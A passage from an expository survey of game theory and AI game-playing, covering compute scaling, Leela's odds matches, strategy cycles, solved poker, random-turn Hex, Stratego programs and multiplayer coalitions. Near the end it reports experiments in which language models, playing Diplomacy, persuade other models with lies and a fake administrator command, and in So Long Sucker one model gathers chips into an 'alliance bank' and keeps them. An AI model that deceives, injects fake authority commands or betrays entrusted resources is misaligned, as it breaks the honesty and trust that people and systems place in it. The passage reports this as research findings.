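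expected score = 1 / (1 + (Cj/Ci)^α)

In both games, α was about 0.55, so a player with twice the training compute scores 59% and one with ten times as much scores 78%. In Hex, 500 Elo points per tenfold increase would give about 95% for ten times the compute. Neumann and Gros do not know why Hex differs, but suggest that the kind of game or the network design may be responsible. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that compute has the same effect on every board size in Jones's results, so researchers can use small-board runs, which need less compute, to plan a larger run.

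The formula relating network size to playing strength stops working near perfect play. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros compared their networks with a program that solves the game. Larger networks stopped improving once they came within ten Elo points of the solver, a gap that gives the stronger player an expected score of 51.4%. For Pentago, they built a nearly perfect opponent by giving their best network ten times as much search and restricting its early moves to proven ones. The gains levelled off near that opponent's strength too.

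Stockfish's results resemble the upper end of these curves, where each doubling adds less than the last. But without a chess equivalent of MoHex, nobody can tell whether the engine is levelling off at perfect play or below it.

### Playing without a knight

Handicap games measure skill in terms of material. One engine starts without one or more of its pieces, which would almost certainly lose the game against an equally strong opponent. If it still scores well, its greater skill has made up for the missing material.

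Most of the recent evidence comes from versions of Leela Chess Zero adapted for odds games and available on Lichess. Sadler explains that finding the best move matters much less in these games than keeping the position tense, and that the engine often has to accept an even worse position to get chances to win. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the developers retrained the network on games in which it played without a knight against an engine that imitates strong humans. The new network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial 18-game match, winning 14 games and losing two. Another engine, Komodo Dragon, had played three earlier matches against grandmasters without a knight, winning three games and losing ten.

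Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the results of two matches at fast speeds. Leela lost to David Navara in March 2024, before the retraining, and in December it beat Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the programs, reported the result of the slower match with Benjamin in a forum discussion with Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. The table also includes two results with a rook missing.

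| Opponent | Missing piece | Time for the human | Leela's wins | Draws | Leela's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navara, 2024 | knight | mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Lenderman, 2024 | knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Liang, 2024 | knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds, and slower | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Benjamin, 2025 | knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds | 1 | 5 | 2 |
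| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 17 players with an average rating of 2166, 2025 | rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 18 | 8 | 5 |

Kaufman (2025) reports the Nakamura result in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* and adds that Nakamura had lost an earlier blitz match by 14 to 2 when Leela was missing only a knight. Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost a blitz session at the same handicap by 8.5 to 0.5.

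The last row comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), which also shows how much extra time helps the human. Without a rook, Leela had a performance rating of about 2909 in blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50. In the slow games, with the same handicap, its performance rating was only 2321. The project estimates that a fair slow match would need a human rated about 2400 if Leela is missing a rook and about 2600 if it is missing a knight. These estimates are rough because many of the players in Jerusalem were teenagers who may have been stronger than their ratings.

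An engine can overcome an even larger handicap in fast games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which Leela started without its queen and its human opponent started without a knight. The human had three minutes plus one second per move. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, finished ahead of Leela, by 20 points to 14.

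The handicap that Leela can overcome depends on how often its opponent makes mistakes. It could give rook odds to blitz players but not to equally strong players with more time. The specialised network improved the results at the same handicap by posing more difficult problems. Every player who beat Leela in the Jerusalem rook games had an accuracy of at least 97% on Lichess, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's. Some players with accuracies of 90% to 92% lost.

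Equally strong engines would make far fewer mistakes than these humans, so the missing piece should normally decide the game. Between closely matched top engines, an advantage much smaller than a knight is enough to win about half the games. One participant in Kaufman's discussion suspected that Leela's approach would work less well against engines. Kaufman replied that the weaker side should avoid exchanges against any opponent, because having eight units of material against nine is better than having four against five. His team had tested the programs only against engines that imitate humans.

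### Cycles of dominance

All these comparisons treat strength as one quantity, but sometimes Ann beats Ben, Ben beats Carol, and Carol beats Ann, as in rock paper scissors. Players who are equal on average can then have very lopsided results against each other, because one style of play beats another.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that the games people enjoy have a common shape. If all the ways of playing a game are stacked by strength, and the width at each level shows the number of cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), the stack is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to everyone, widest in the middle, and narrow again at the top. Players of middling skill have many styles with different weaknesses, so each style works against some opponents but not others. As players improve, the weaknesses disappear and skill matters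 more than style.

A theorem shows that Go contains very long cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Each player can use the early moves to place stones in her own half of the board, in an order that encodes an identity number of about 1,000 bits. Each player then reads the other's number, looks up the pair in a table fixed in advance, and resigns if the table says so. The table can specify any pattern of wins and losses, so it can include a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Nobody would play these strategies to win, and the theorem doesn't prove that cycles get shorter among the strongest strategies.

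Czarnecki and colleagues tested that part by experiment. For each game, they took two standard search methods, varied how far each one searched and how it broke ties at random, and added programs designed to lose, for about 1,000 players in total. They had the players play each other and sorted them into layers. The first layer contains every player in the equilibrium mixture, the combination of players that no single player can beat on average. They removed this layer, found the equilibrium among the remaining players, and repeated this until none were left. If the players were rock, paper, scissors and a fourth that always loses, the first layer would contain rock, paper and scissors, and the second would contain only the fourth player. A large layer therefore indicates many cycles at that level.

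Across nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a three-by-three board, the layers were largest at middling strength and smaller for both weaker and stronger play. The data for the computer game StarCraft II came from players that a learning program produced in training. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi (Chinese chess) from an online platform, with the most cycles around the middle of the rating range.

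Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated learning with a pool of players, repeatedly replacing the oldest with the weakest available player that beat the pool on average. Small pools cycled through the same players, while pools above a certain size nearly always reached the strongest ones. This supports the suspicion that KataGo's weakness to ring attacks came from training against opponents too similar to itself.

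Cycles must vanish at perfect play in games like chess and Go, because nobody can outscore a perfect player over both colours. How close to perfect a player must be is less clear. The experiment used small boards and ordinary search programs, and humans played the xiangqi games, so neither tested the strongest play in a large game. KataGo is far stronger than any human, yet it belongs to a cycle with professionals, amateurs and the program trained to attack it. In a large game, cycles may not become rare until well above the level at which ordinary opponents stop winning.

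The pattern also fails in some games, such as Blotto, where two players secretly divide their soldiers among several battlefields and whoever sends more soldiers to a battlefield wins it. A good player has to vary the division unpredictably, because an opponent who could guess it would win. In the experiment, the layers in Blotto kept growing with skill, so stronger players needed more variety rather than less. Two perfect players of such a game can keep beating each other indefinitely.

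## Games with chance and hidden information

In games with dice or a shuffled deck, perfect players no longer get the same result every time. Backward induction still works when both players can see everything, as in backgammon, but the value of a position before a roll is the average over all possible rolls. Suppose Ann can agree to a draw, worth half a point, or roll a die and win with a 3 or higher. Rolling is worth two-thirds of a point on average, so if Ann plays perfectly she rolls, and she loses one time in three. Losing this way doesn't mean she made a mistake, because the game-theoretic value is an average that her results approach only over many games.

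### Why hidden information calls for randomness

A perfect chess player could publish her strategy in advance without losing anything, but in Matching Pennies, a player who announces that she will show heads can be beaten every time. Her best strategy is to toss the coin, so that she breaks even on average whatever her opponent does. Game theorists call a plan that includes random choices a mixed strategy.

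In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies has a value v, provided that players may use mixed strategies. One player has a strategy that guarantees an average of at least v, and the other has a strategy that holds that average to at most v. This minimax theorem extends Zermelo's theorem to games with hidden information and simultaneous moves. If both players use such strategies, they are in equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

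Poker players need mixed strategies because their bets reveal information about their cards. If a player bets only with strong cards, her opponents will fold whenever she bets. If she sometimes bets with weak cards too, they have to call more often, and her strong cards win more.

### Poker with three cards

In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, analysed a game small enough to solve by hand. Ann and Ben each put in an ante of one unit and draw one card from a deck numbered 1, 2 and 3. Ann acts first and may pass or bet one more unit. If both pass or both bet, the higher card wins. A player who passes after the other has bet loses the ante.

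Nobody should call a bet with a 1 or give up with a 3. Ann should pass at first with a 2, and Ben should pass with a 2 if Ann has passed. Ben's two hard decisions are how often to bluff with a 1 after Ann passes and how often to call with a 2 after she bets.

Ben should bluff with a 1 just often enough that Ann, holding a 2, does equally well by calling or giving up. She loses 1 if she gives up. If she calls, she loses 2 against a 3 and wins 2 against a 1. Ben always bets with a 3, so if he bluffs with probability x, her average result from calling is (2x − 2)/(1 + x), which equals −1 when x is one-third. By similar algebra, Ben should call with a 2 one-third of the time, which leaves Ann with nothing to gain or lose by bluffing with a 1.

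The table shows Ann's average result for each of the six equally likely deals if Ben plays this way and Ann always passes at first, then gives up with a 1 or a 2 if he bets.

| Ann's card | Ben's card | What happens | Ann's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | both pass | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | Ben bets, Ann gives up | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | Ben bluffs a third of the time and Ann gives up; otherwise both pass | +1/3 |
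| 2 | 3 | Ben bets, Ann gives up | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | Ben bluffs a third of the time and Ann calls; otherwise both pass | +4/3 |
| 3 | 2 | both pass | +1 |

Ann's averages for the six deals add up to −1/3, so she loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand. No other strategy does better for her against Ben's. But she cannot safely give up every time she holds a 2, because Ben could then bluff with every 1 and triple her average loss to 1/6. If she calls with a 2 one time in three, he cannot average more than 1/18 per hand. The value of the game for the first player is therefore −1/18.

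Ben also does worse if he is predictable. If he never bluffs, Ann can safely fold a 2 whenever he bets, and by betting her 3s she wins an average of 1/18 per hand instead of losing 1/18.

Kuhn suggested that the first player's disadvantage comes from having to take the initiative. The disadvantage also depends on the size of the bet. If players may bet two units instead of one, the value of the game becomes zero and neither player needs to randomise. An edge of this kind is only a small average profit, and either player can win any single hand, whereas the first player in Connect Four can force a win.

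### Solving a full-sized poker game

Heads-up limit hold'em is a two-player version of Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, in which the rules fix the size of the bets and the number of raises. In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had "essentially weakly solved" it. Their result does not extend to a table of six, because the minimax theorem's guarantee covers only two players.

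The game has about 3.2 × 10^14 decision points, or 1.4 × 10^13 once equivalent hands are merged. The program finds a strategy by playing both sides over many rounds. For every decision, it calculates how much more a player would have won on average by folding, calling or raising than by following the current strategy. This difference is the action's regret, and the program adds it up over the rounds. In the next round, it chooses among the actions with positive total regret in proportion to those totals. If raising has a total of 3 and calling has 1, for example, it raises 75% of the time. As the rounds continue, the strategies approach an equilibrium.

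In the older version of this method, an action that had done badly could build up a large negative total and take many rounds to recover. The new version, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero, so the program tries an action again as soon as it proves useful. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) credits the idea to a hobbyist, Oskari Tammelin, who became one of Bowling's co-authors. The computation ran for 68.5 days on 200 computers and completed 1,579 rounds.

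The researchers then calculated the strategy's exploitability, its average loss to an opponent who knows the strategy and plays perfectly against it. It was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the unit of stakes. Such an opponent could play 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years and still have about a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind. Bowling and colleagues called the game *essentially* solved because no one could reliably tell their strategy from a perfect one in a lifetime of play.

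The solution also shows that the dealer has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Poker players already believed the dealer had an advantage, but nobody had proved it. The advantage comes from the rules and remains when both players play perfectly. Over a match it cancels out, because the players take turns as dealer.

### How chance hides skill

The dealer's advantage is tiny compared with the swings of a single hand. Bowling and colleagues put the standard deviation of a hand, a measure of how widely its results vary, at about five big blinds. If a player's edge is e per hand and the standard deviation is σ, then after n hands her average total is ne, while the standard deviation of that total is σ√n. She has a 95% chance of being ahead when the first is 1.64 times the second, which gives:

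n = (1.64 × σ / e)²

Professionals commonly aim to win about 0.05 big blinds per hand from a weaker opponent. With e = 0.05 and σ = 5, n is about 27,000 hands, or 135 hours of play at 200 hands an hour. An edge one-fifth that size requires 25 times as many hands, about 670,000.

The extended version of *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) tested the solution, named Cepheus, against older programs. Each pair played a million hands twice, with the same cards but swapped seats, which removes much of the luck of the deal. The table gives the losses of three older programs in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

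| Program | Loss to a perfect exploiter | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 |

The 2009 program did better than its predecessor against Cepheus even though it was much easier to exploit. Top programs of that period also beat one another by only tiny margins while differing widely in exploitability. As with KataGo, close results between strong programs did not mean that either was close to perfect play. Results against Cepheus are also a weak test of how close a program is to perfect play, since an equilibrium strategy is not designed to exploit an opponent's particular mistakes.

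Luck also makes it hard to tell which human players are good. Visitors to the project's website played millions of hands against Cepheus, and the highest scorers were more likely to be the luckiest than the best. The researchers therefore ranked the 821 most active accounts on half of each player's hands and measured their results on the other half. Even the top fifth lost 0.087 big blinds per hand.

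*ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* (2021) describes a method by Öchsler, Dürsch and Lambrecht for estimating the balance of skill and luck in different games. The method fits Elo ratings to the results of each game's players, and a wider spread of ratings indicates a larger role for skill. By this measure, poker involves about as much skill as chess would if coin tosses decided 75% of games. A chess player who normally scored 90% against an opponent would then score 60%.

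This measure depends on who plays as well as on the rules. In a league of identical players, everyone would have the same rating and even chess would look like pure chance. *Ludometrics* (2018) argues that skill and luck should be treated as separate quantities, since tic-tac-toe has little of either and poker has a lot of both. *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (Jerdee and Newman, 2023) fits a model that estimates luck separately from the number of distinct levels of ability. In most of the sports and games it studied, the small gaps between levels were enough to explain the upsets, with little sign of extra luck.

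### Hex with a coin toss

In random-turn Hex, players toss a fair coin before each turn to decide who places the next stone, and the other rules stay the same. *Random-Turn Hex and Other Selection Games* (Peres, Schramm and colleagues, 2007) proved that each player's chance of winning under optimal play is exactly the same as if both placed their stones at random.

The proof relies on one player copying the other's strategy, as Nash's proof for ordinary Hex does. Suppose Ben plays an optimal strategy and Ann plays the same one. Before each toss, both want the same hexagon, and the coin decides whose colour it gets. Each hexagon therefore goes to Ann with probability one-half, independently of the others, as in a random colouring of the board. Ann can always copy Ben in this way, so she can guarantee at least the chance of winning that a random colouring would give her. Ben can do the same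 by copying Ann, so neither can get more than that. On the standard board, which treats the two sides alike, each has a 50% chance.

Suppose two empty hexagons remain on a Hex board and Ann needs only one of them to complete her chain. In ordinary Hex she is certain to win, because if Ben takes one she takes the other. In random-turn Hex, where a coin toss decides who makes each move, she loses if Ben wins both tosses, so her chance of winning is 75%.

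The players still have to choose well, because a player who ignores the best move will lose more than half her games against one who doesn't. The best move is the hexagon most likely to decide the game if the rest of the board were filled at random, and it is the same for both players. A computer can estimate it by filling the board at random many times and counting how often each hexagon decides the winner.

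The theorem covers any game in which players claim items one at a time from a fixed set and the final division decides the payoff. Peres and colleagues give the example of two captains picking baseball teams. If a coin decides who picks next, each captain must choose carefully, because the other will exploit a mistake. Yet when both choose perfectly, the final teams look no different from teams picked at random. If only two of the available players can pitch, there is an even chance that they will end up on the same team.

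Random-turn Hex, in which a coin toss decides who moves each turn, is the clearest case of luck alone deciding the winner between equally skilled players. By contrast, equal players may draw in chess because the position is balanced, and in poker the dealer has an edge.

A slightly unfair coin can change this completely. If Ann wins each toss with any fixed probability above one-half, her chance of winning the game approaches 100% as the board grows. In a simpler game from the same family, the winner of each toss claims a cell, and whoever ends up with more cells wins. If Ann wins 55% of the tosses, she wins about 84% of games with 101 cells and 99.9% of games with 1,001 cells. Her advantage on each toss is the same in both games, but it adds up over more tosses in the longer one.

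Peres and colleagues suggest that random-turn games are natural models for conflicts between political parties, businesses or armies, which do not take turns and cannot fully predict whether their efforts will succeed. They offer this as a philosophical remark and do not test it. The theorem also assumes that both sides want the same items, that no item changes hands once taken, and that neither side can influence the coin.

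### Stratego

Stratego is a long board game with hidden information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. When two pieces meet, both are revealed, and the higher rank usually wins. A player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in Texas hold'em. The methods that worked for poker require too much computation with so many possibilities.

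DeepMind's program DeepNash, described in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), used no search. It learned through self-play, using a method designed to move towards an equilibrium, and its developers reported that it had reached the level of human experts. It won 42 of 50 counted games on the online platform Gravon and ranked third there, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

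Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, are more sceptical. They note that most strong players had left Gravon by then and that DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, and its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it met. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, so they have an interest in the comparison. They asked DeepMind for a match, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

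Their own program, Ataraxos, also learns by playing itself. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. In games with hidden information, self-play can get caught in cycles, as in rock paper scissors. Ataraxos limits this by penalising strategies that become too predictable and by restricting how much each update can change them. It starts with strong penalties and large updates, and reduces both as training goes on.

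During a game, a separate network predicts the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos then plays out its candidate moves against many such predictions and shifts its strategy towards the moves that do best. In its main match, this took about 1.3 seconds per move. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million.

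Ataraxos won 15 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer could look for weaknesses from one game to the next, and he knew the program would not adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, visitors played 40 games against Ataraxos and won two.

Strong programs lose more often in shorter games with more luck. In Barrage Stratego, which has only eight pieces a side, versions of Ataraxos won 122, lost 64 and drew 14 of 200 games against three of the world's top four players. Generals.io is a real-time strategy game in which players cannot see the whole map. The program described in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Although it was clearly the better player, it lost more than a quarter of the games.

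Sokota and colleagues attribute part of this to the randomness that good play requires. A Stratego player has to take risks and vary her setups, so a competent opponent will sometimes guess right. These guesses could still decide individual games between two copies of Ataraxos.

### One game or many

Whether luck or the rules matter more between equally strong players depends on how many times they play. The table shows the approximate chance that a player is ahead after a given number of hands of limit hold'em, calculated with the earlier formula.

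| Hands played | Always the dealer, equal skill | Alternating dealer, equal skill | Alternating dealer, professional's edge of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57% | 50% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 50% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 50% | 84% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 99.9% |

After 100 hands, the advantage of always being the dealer is barely visible, and a professional's greater skill is even harder to see. After 100,000 hands, each is almost certain to be clear. Equally strong players who take turns as dealer have no advantage over each other, however many hands they play.

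Equally strong players can end up with different winnings. As they play more hands, the difference per hand tends to shrink, but the gap between their totals tends to grow. After 10,000 hands, the standard deviation of one player's total is 500 big blinds, or 0.05 big blinds per hand. Cash players can tolerate such swings if they have enough money to keep playing.

The result is different if they play until one of them has nothing left. Suppose Ann starts with 200 chips and Ben with 100, and neither has an edge. Ann's average holding stays at 200, but she must finish with either 300 chips or none, so she wins everything with probability two-thirds. Despite equal skill, Ben is twice as likely to be ruined because he can survive fewer losses.

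## Games with three or more players

In two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy protects the player who uses it against any opponent. Suppose Ann and Ben are playing an equilibrium. If Ben departs from it and loses money as a result, the money can only go to Ann. With a third player, Carol, at the table, the money may go to her instead, and Ben's choices can even cost Ann money while she keeps to her equilibrium strategy. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020) pointed out that research on two-player zero-sum games, which long guided work on AI, leaves out cooperation between players.

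Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Securing Equal Share* that every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game has the same payoffs. With three or more players, equilibria can have different payoffs, and if each player follows a different equilibrium, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium.

Their example is a small voting game. Ann, Ben and Carol each choose 0 or 1 at the same moment. If all three choose the same number, nobody pays. Otherwise the odd one out pays one unit, and the other two get half a unit each. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, because anyone who switched alone would have to pay, and so is everyone choosing 1. But if Ann follows the first equilibrium while the others follow the second, she loses a unit every time.

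Tossing a coin protects a player in Matching Pennies, but it does not protect Ann here. If Ben and Carol agree beforehand to choose the same number, Ann is the odd one out half the time and loses half a unit per game on average. The rules treat all three players alike, so an equal share would be zero. Ge and colleagues prove that a player can be sure of an equal share in every game of this kind only if her opponents all use the same strategy and change it slowly enough for her to learn it.

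Even when both conditions hold, a program that learns by playing copies of itself can earn less than its share. In one experiment, each of the two opponents chose 1 with 51% probability in every game, so choosing 1 earned about 0.01 units per game and choosing 0 lost about as much. Several versions of self-play settled on 0 in 42% to 52% of runs, because copies playing each other are rewarded for agreeing on either number. A program that learned from the opponents' choices settled on 1 in every run.

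### Dividing a prize by majority vote

Suppose three players have to divide 100 units by majority vote. Any two can vote to take everything. If Ann and Ben agree on 50 each, Carol can offer Ben 60 and keep 40. Ann, who now has nothing, can offer Carol 50. That leaves Ben with nothing, so he has a reason to make an offer of his own.

No division of the prize is stable. If two players hold less than 100 between them, they can vote together, take the whole prize and both end up with more. A stable division would need every pair to hold at least 100. Adding up the three pairs counts each player twice, so the three players together would need at least 150, but there are only 100 to divide. For example, if the prize is split equally, any two players can raise their shares from about 33 to 50 by excluding the third.

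Unlike in chess, perfect play does not determine the outcome of this game. If all three pairs of players were equally likely to form, each player would win a third of the prize on average, but nothing in the rules makes the pairs equally likely.

### A three-way duel

Alliances can form without any talk or promises. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol take turns shooting at one another, in that order, until one is left. Ann hits her target one time in three, Ben two times in three, and Carol every time. Each wants to be the sole survivor, and a player may miss on purpose.

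The last two players fight a duel. If Ben shoots first at Ann, she survives only if he misses, and then she either hits him or faces his next shot. Her chance of winning, x, therefore satisfies x = 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × x), which gives x = 1/7. If Ann shoots first at Ben, her chance is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/7 = 3/7. Against Carol she gets at most one shot, so her chance is 1/3 if she shoots first and zero if Carol does.

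If all three are alive on Carol's turn, she should shoot Ben, because Ann would then kill her one time in three, whereas Ben would kill her two times in three if she shot Ann instead. Missing on purpose would give Ben another shot at her. Ben has to shoot at Carol on his turn, because she will kill him if she is alive on hers.

If Ann misses on purpose, Ben hits Carol with probability 2/3, and Ann then has the first shot at Ben. If Ben misses, Carol kills him and Ann has one shot at Carol. The chances of survival are:

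- Ann: 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63
- Ben: 2/3 × 4/7 = 24/63
- Carol: 1/3 × 2/3 = 14/63

The table shows why Ann should not try to hit anyone on her first turn.

| Ann's first shot | If she hits | If she misses | Her chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| deliberately misses | – | 25/63 | 39.7% |
| at Carol | 1/7, because Ben shoots next | 25/63 | 31.2% |
| at Ben | 0, because Carol shoots next | 25/63 | 26.5% |

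Ann, the worst shot, has the best chance of winning, and Carol, who never misses, has the worst. Ann and Ben have made no agreement, but both gain from Carol's death, and Ann does best by leaving the shooting to Ben. The result could change if each player cared only about staying alive and did not mind the others surviving, because all three could then miss on purpose every time.

### Kingmaking

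Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol are perfect shots in a three-way duel, Ann shoots first, and each must hit someone on their turn. Whichever opponent Ann kills, the other then kills her. She cannot win, but she decides who does, which makes her a kingmaker. If players may instead miss on purpose and each wants to survive, nobody shoots anyone and the duel never ends. The outcome between three equal and perfect players can thus depend on a single rule.

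A milder form of kingmaking occurs in poker. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, studied Kuhn's game with a third player and a fourth card. In the equilibria they found, Ann, who acts first, always passes at the start. Ben, who acts next, may bet with his weakest cards, a 1 or a 2, up to a quarter of the time. Betting them more often doesn't change his own average result, but it moves chips from Ann to Carol, the third player.

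| How often Ben bets with a 1 or a 2 | Ann's average per hand | Ben's average | Carol's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | −0.021 | −0.021 | +0.042 |
| a quarter of the time | −0.031 | −0.021 | +0.052 |

Ben can therefore increase Ann's losses by half without reducing his own payoff. All three players are in equilibrium in both rows, so Ann cannot do better by changing her strategy alone. In the two-player version, no opponent can lower a perfect player's average below the value of the game.

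Szafron and colleagues also give a case in which all three players use strategies from this family, but from different equilibria. Ben bets a quarter of the time with a 1 and never with a 2, while Carol's strategy comes from an equilibrium in which Ben bets differently. Ben then loses 0.031 per hand instead of 0.021. He can avoid the extra loss by betting equally often with both cards, but a player has to study the whole family of equilibria to know that.

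### What a large coalition can guarantee

If the players have already formed teams, symmetry gives a large team some protection. Jessica Taylor proved this for unit-sum games in a forum post, *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a nonnegative share of a total of 1. The shares may also depend on an unknown fact about the world. The game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions swaps their shares and leaves the other players' shares unchanged.

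Suppose nine players split into a team of six and a team of three. The six find out the three's strategy, divide into two groups of three, and have each group use that strategy independently. All three groups now play alike, so by symmetry each expects the same share, which is at most a third. The team of six therefore expects at least two-thirds, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

A coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above 1, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total. Half the players can secure half, and three-quarters can secure three-quarters. A coalition whose size falls between two of these fractions is guaranteed only the smaller one, and a commenter on Taylor's post noted that one cannot do better in general. For example, let five players each choose red or blue. Everyone who picked the more common colour pays one unit, and those who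 picked the other colour share the payments equally. If two allies choose different colours, the other three always lose as a group, and their smallest combined loss is half a unit, when they split two against one. When the payoffs are rescaled so that the shares add up to 1, the three get exactly half of the total, although they make up 60% of the players.

Small coalitions have no such guarantee. Taylor describes a game in which each player names a number and the players who named the most popular one split the total. A majority team can agree on a random number, which outsiders will rarely guess. With enough numbers to choose from, the outsiders' expected share is arbitrarily close to zero.

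The large coalition must also know its opponents' strategy and be able to copy it. Taylor considers copying a major difficulty outside games because the right way to gain resources depends on facts such as where one is, so a coalition would have to find the equivalent of its rivals' actions for its own situation. Her result gives some hope if most of the powerful AI systems share human values. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) takes up a related idea for competition between humans and AI. The theorem does not cover how the coalition forms or whether its members can agree on how to divide what they win.

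### Poker and Diplomacy programs

Some programs play many-player games very well despite these problems. Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2019 as superhuman at six-player poker, learned from scratch by playing copies of itself. Ge and colleagues count it among the strong programs with little theoretical support, and the same basic method fails in their voting game.

They also suggest why such programs may do well anyway. Facing five strangers drawn from a large pool is, on average, nearly the same as facing five copies of the pool's typical strategy. If payoffs range from −1 to 1 and the pool has 10,000 players, the average payoff in a six-player game differs by at most 0.0032 between the two cases. This roughly satisfies the condition that opponents play alike, and one newcomer hardly changes how the pool plays. Poker's rules also forbid collusion, which removes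 most of the advantage that Ben and Carol had in the voting game. The reasoning does not apply to five opponents who have agreed to work against the program.

Diplomacy depends on alliances, which poker forbids. Seven players each control a European power. They negotiate in private, without binding agreements, and then reveal their orders simultaneously. Every army and fleet has the same strength, so a unit cannot dislodge another on its own. The attacker needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player.

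Cicero, a program from Meta, reached human-level play in Diplomacy. According to *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), it combined a planning algorithm with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters that wrote its negotiation messages, and it relied on extensive training on human games. The paper also cites a 2024 analysis that attributed Cicero's success mainly to better strategy rather than better communication.

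Duffy and colleagues had general-purpose language models play Diplomacy without special training. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a smaller model. Larger models generally did better. Two of the best, OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, differed by only 0.65 points when the players could negotiate, a gap that could easily be chance. Without negotiation, o3 led by 3.1 points, a gap much less likely to be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3, which stayed on good terms with the other powers, held back from taking its allies' territory. If so, the two models scored about the same with negotiation because of o3's alliances, despite a difference in skill.

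The models' attitudes towards a power also usually worsened as its forces grew, which tends to hold a leader back in a way that has no counterpart in chess. In a separate test, Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every power considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win the others over in one round of talks. Lies and apologies worked more often than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake administrator command inserted into Turkey's messages worked about as often as the best of these methods and shifted attitudes more than twice as far. All the targets were copies of one small model, so other models may react differently.

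### So Long Sucker

Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik designed So Long Sucker in 1950 to encourage betrayal. Four players start with chips of their own colour and take turns adding chips to piles. A player captures a pile by adding a chip that matches the colour of the one beneath it. Players who run out of chips must ask the others for some, and are eliminated if nobody gives them any. The last player left wins. *So Long Sucker* (2024), an analysis of the game's endgames, notes that the number of chips a player holds does not determine who wins, and that a player can win with no chips left.

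In January 2026, a hobbyist had four language models play the game against each other, first without messages and then with messages. Apart Research's *Deception Scales* gives the share of games each model won.

| Model | 3 chips, silent | 3 chips, talking | 7 chips, silent | 7 chips, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.3% | 34.9% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.4% | 32.6% | 20% | 10% |
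| Kimi K2 | 4.7% | 16.3% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.6% | 16.3% | 0% | 0% |

The best player in the short silent game did badly in the long one. The seven-chip results are all multiples of ten, so each may rest on as few as ten games. In the longer games, Gemini often offered to hold other players' chips in what it called an "alliance bank", then kept them. A reader of the author's forum summary, *So Long Sucker*, objected that Gemini's opponents were all small open models, so the players were hardly equals.

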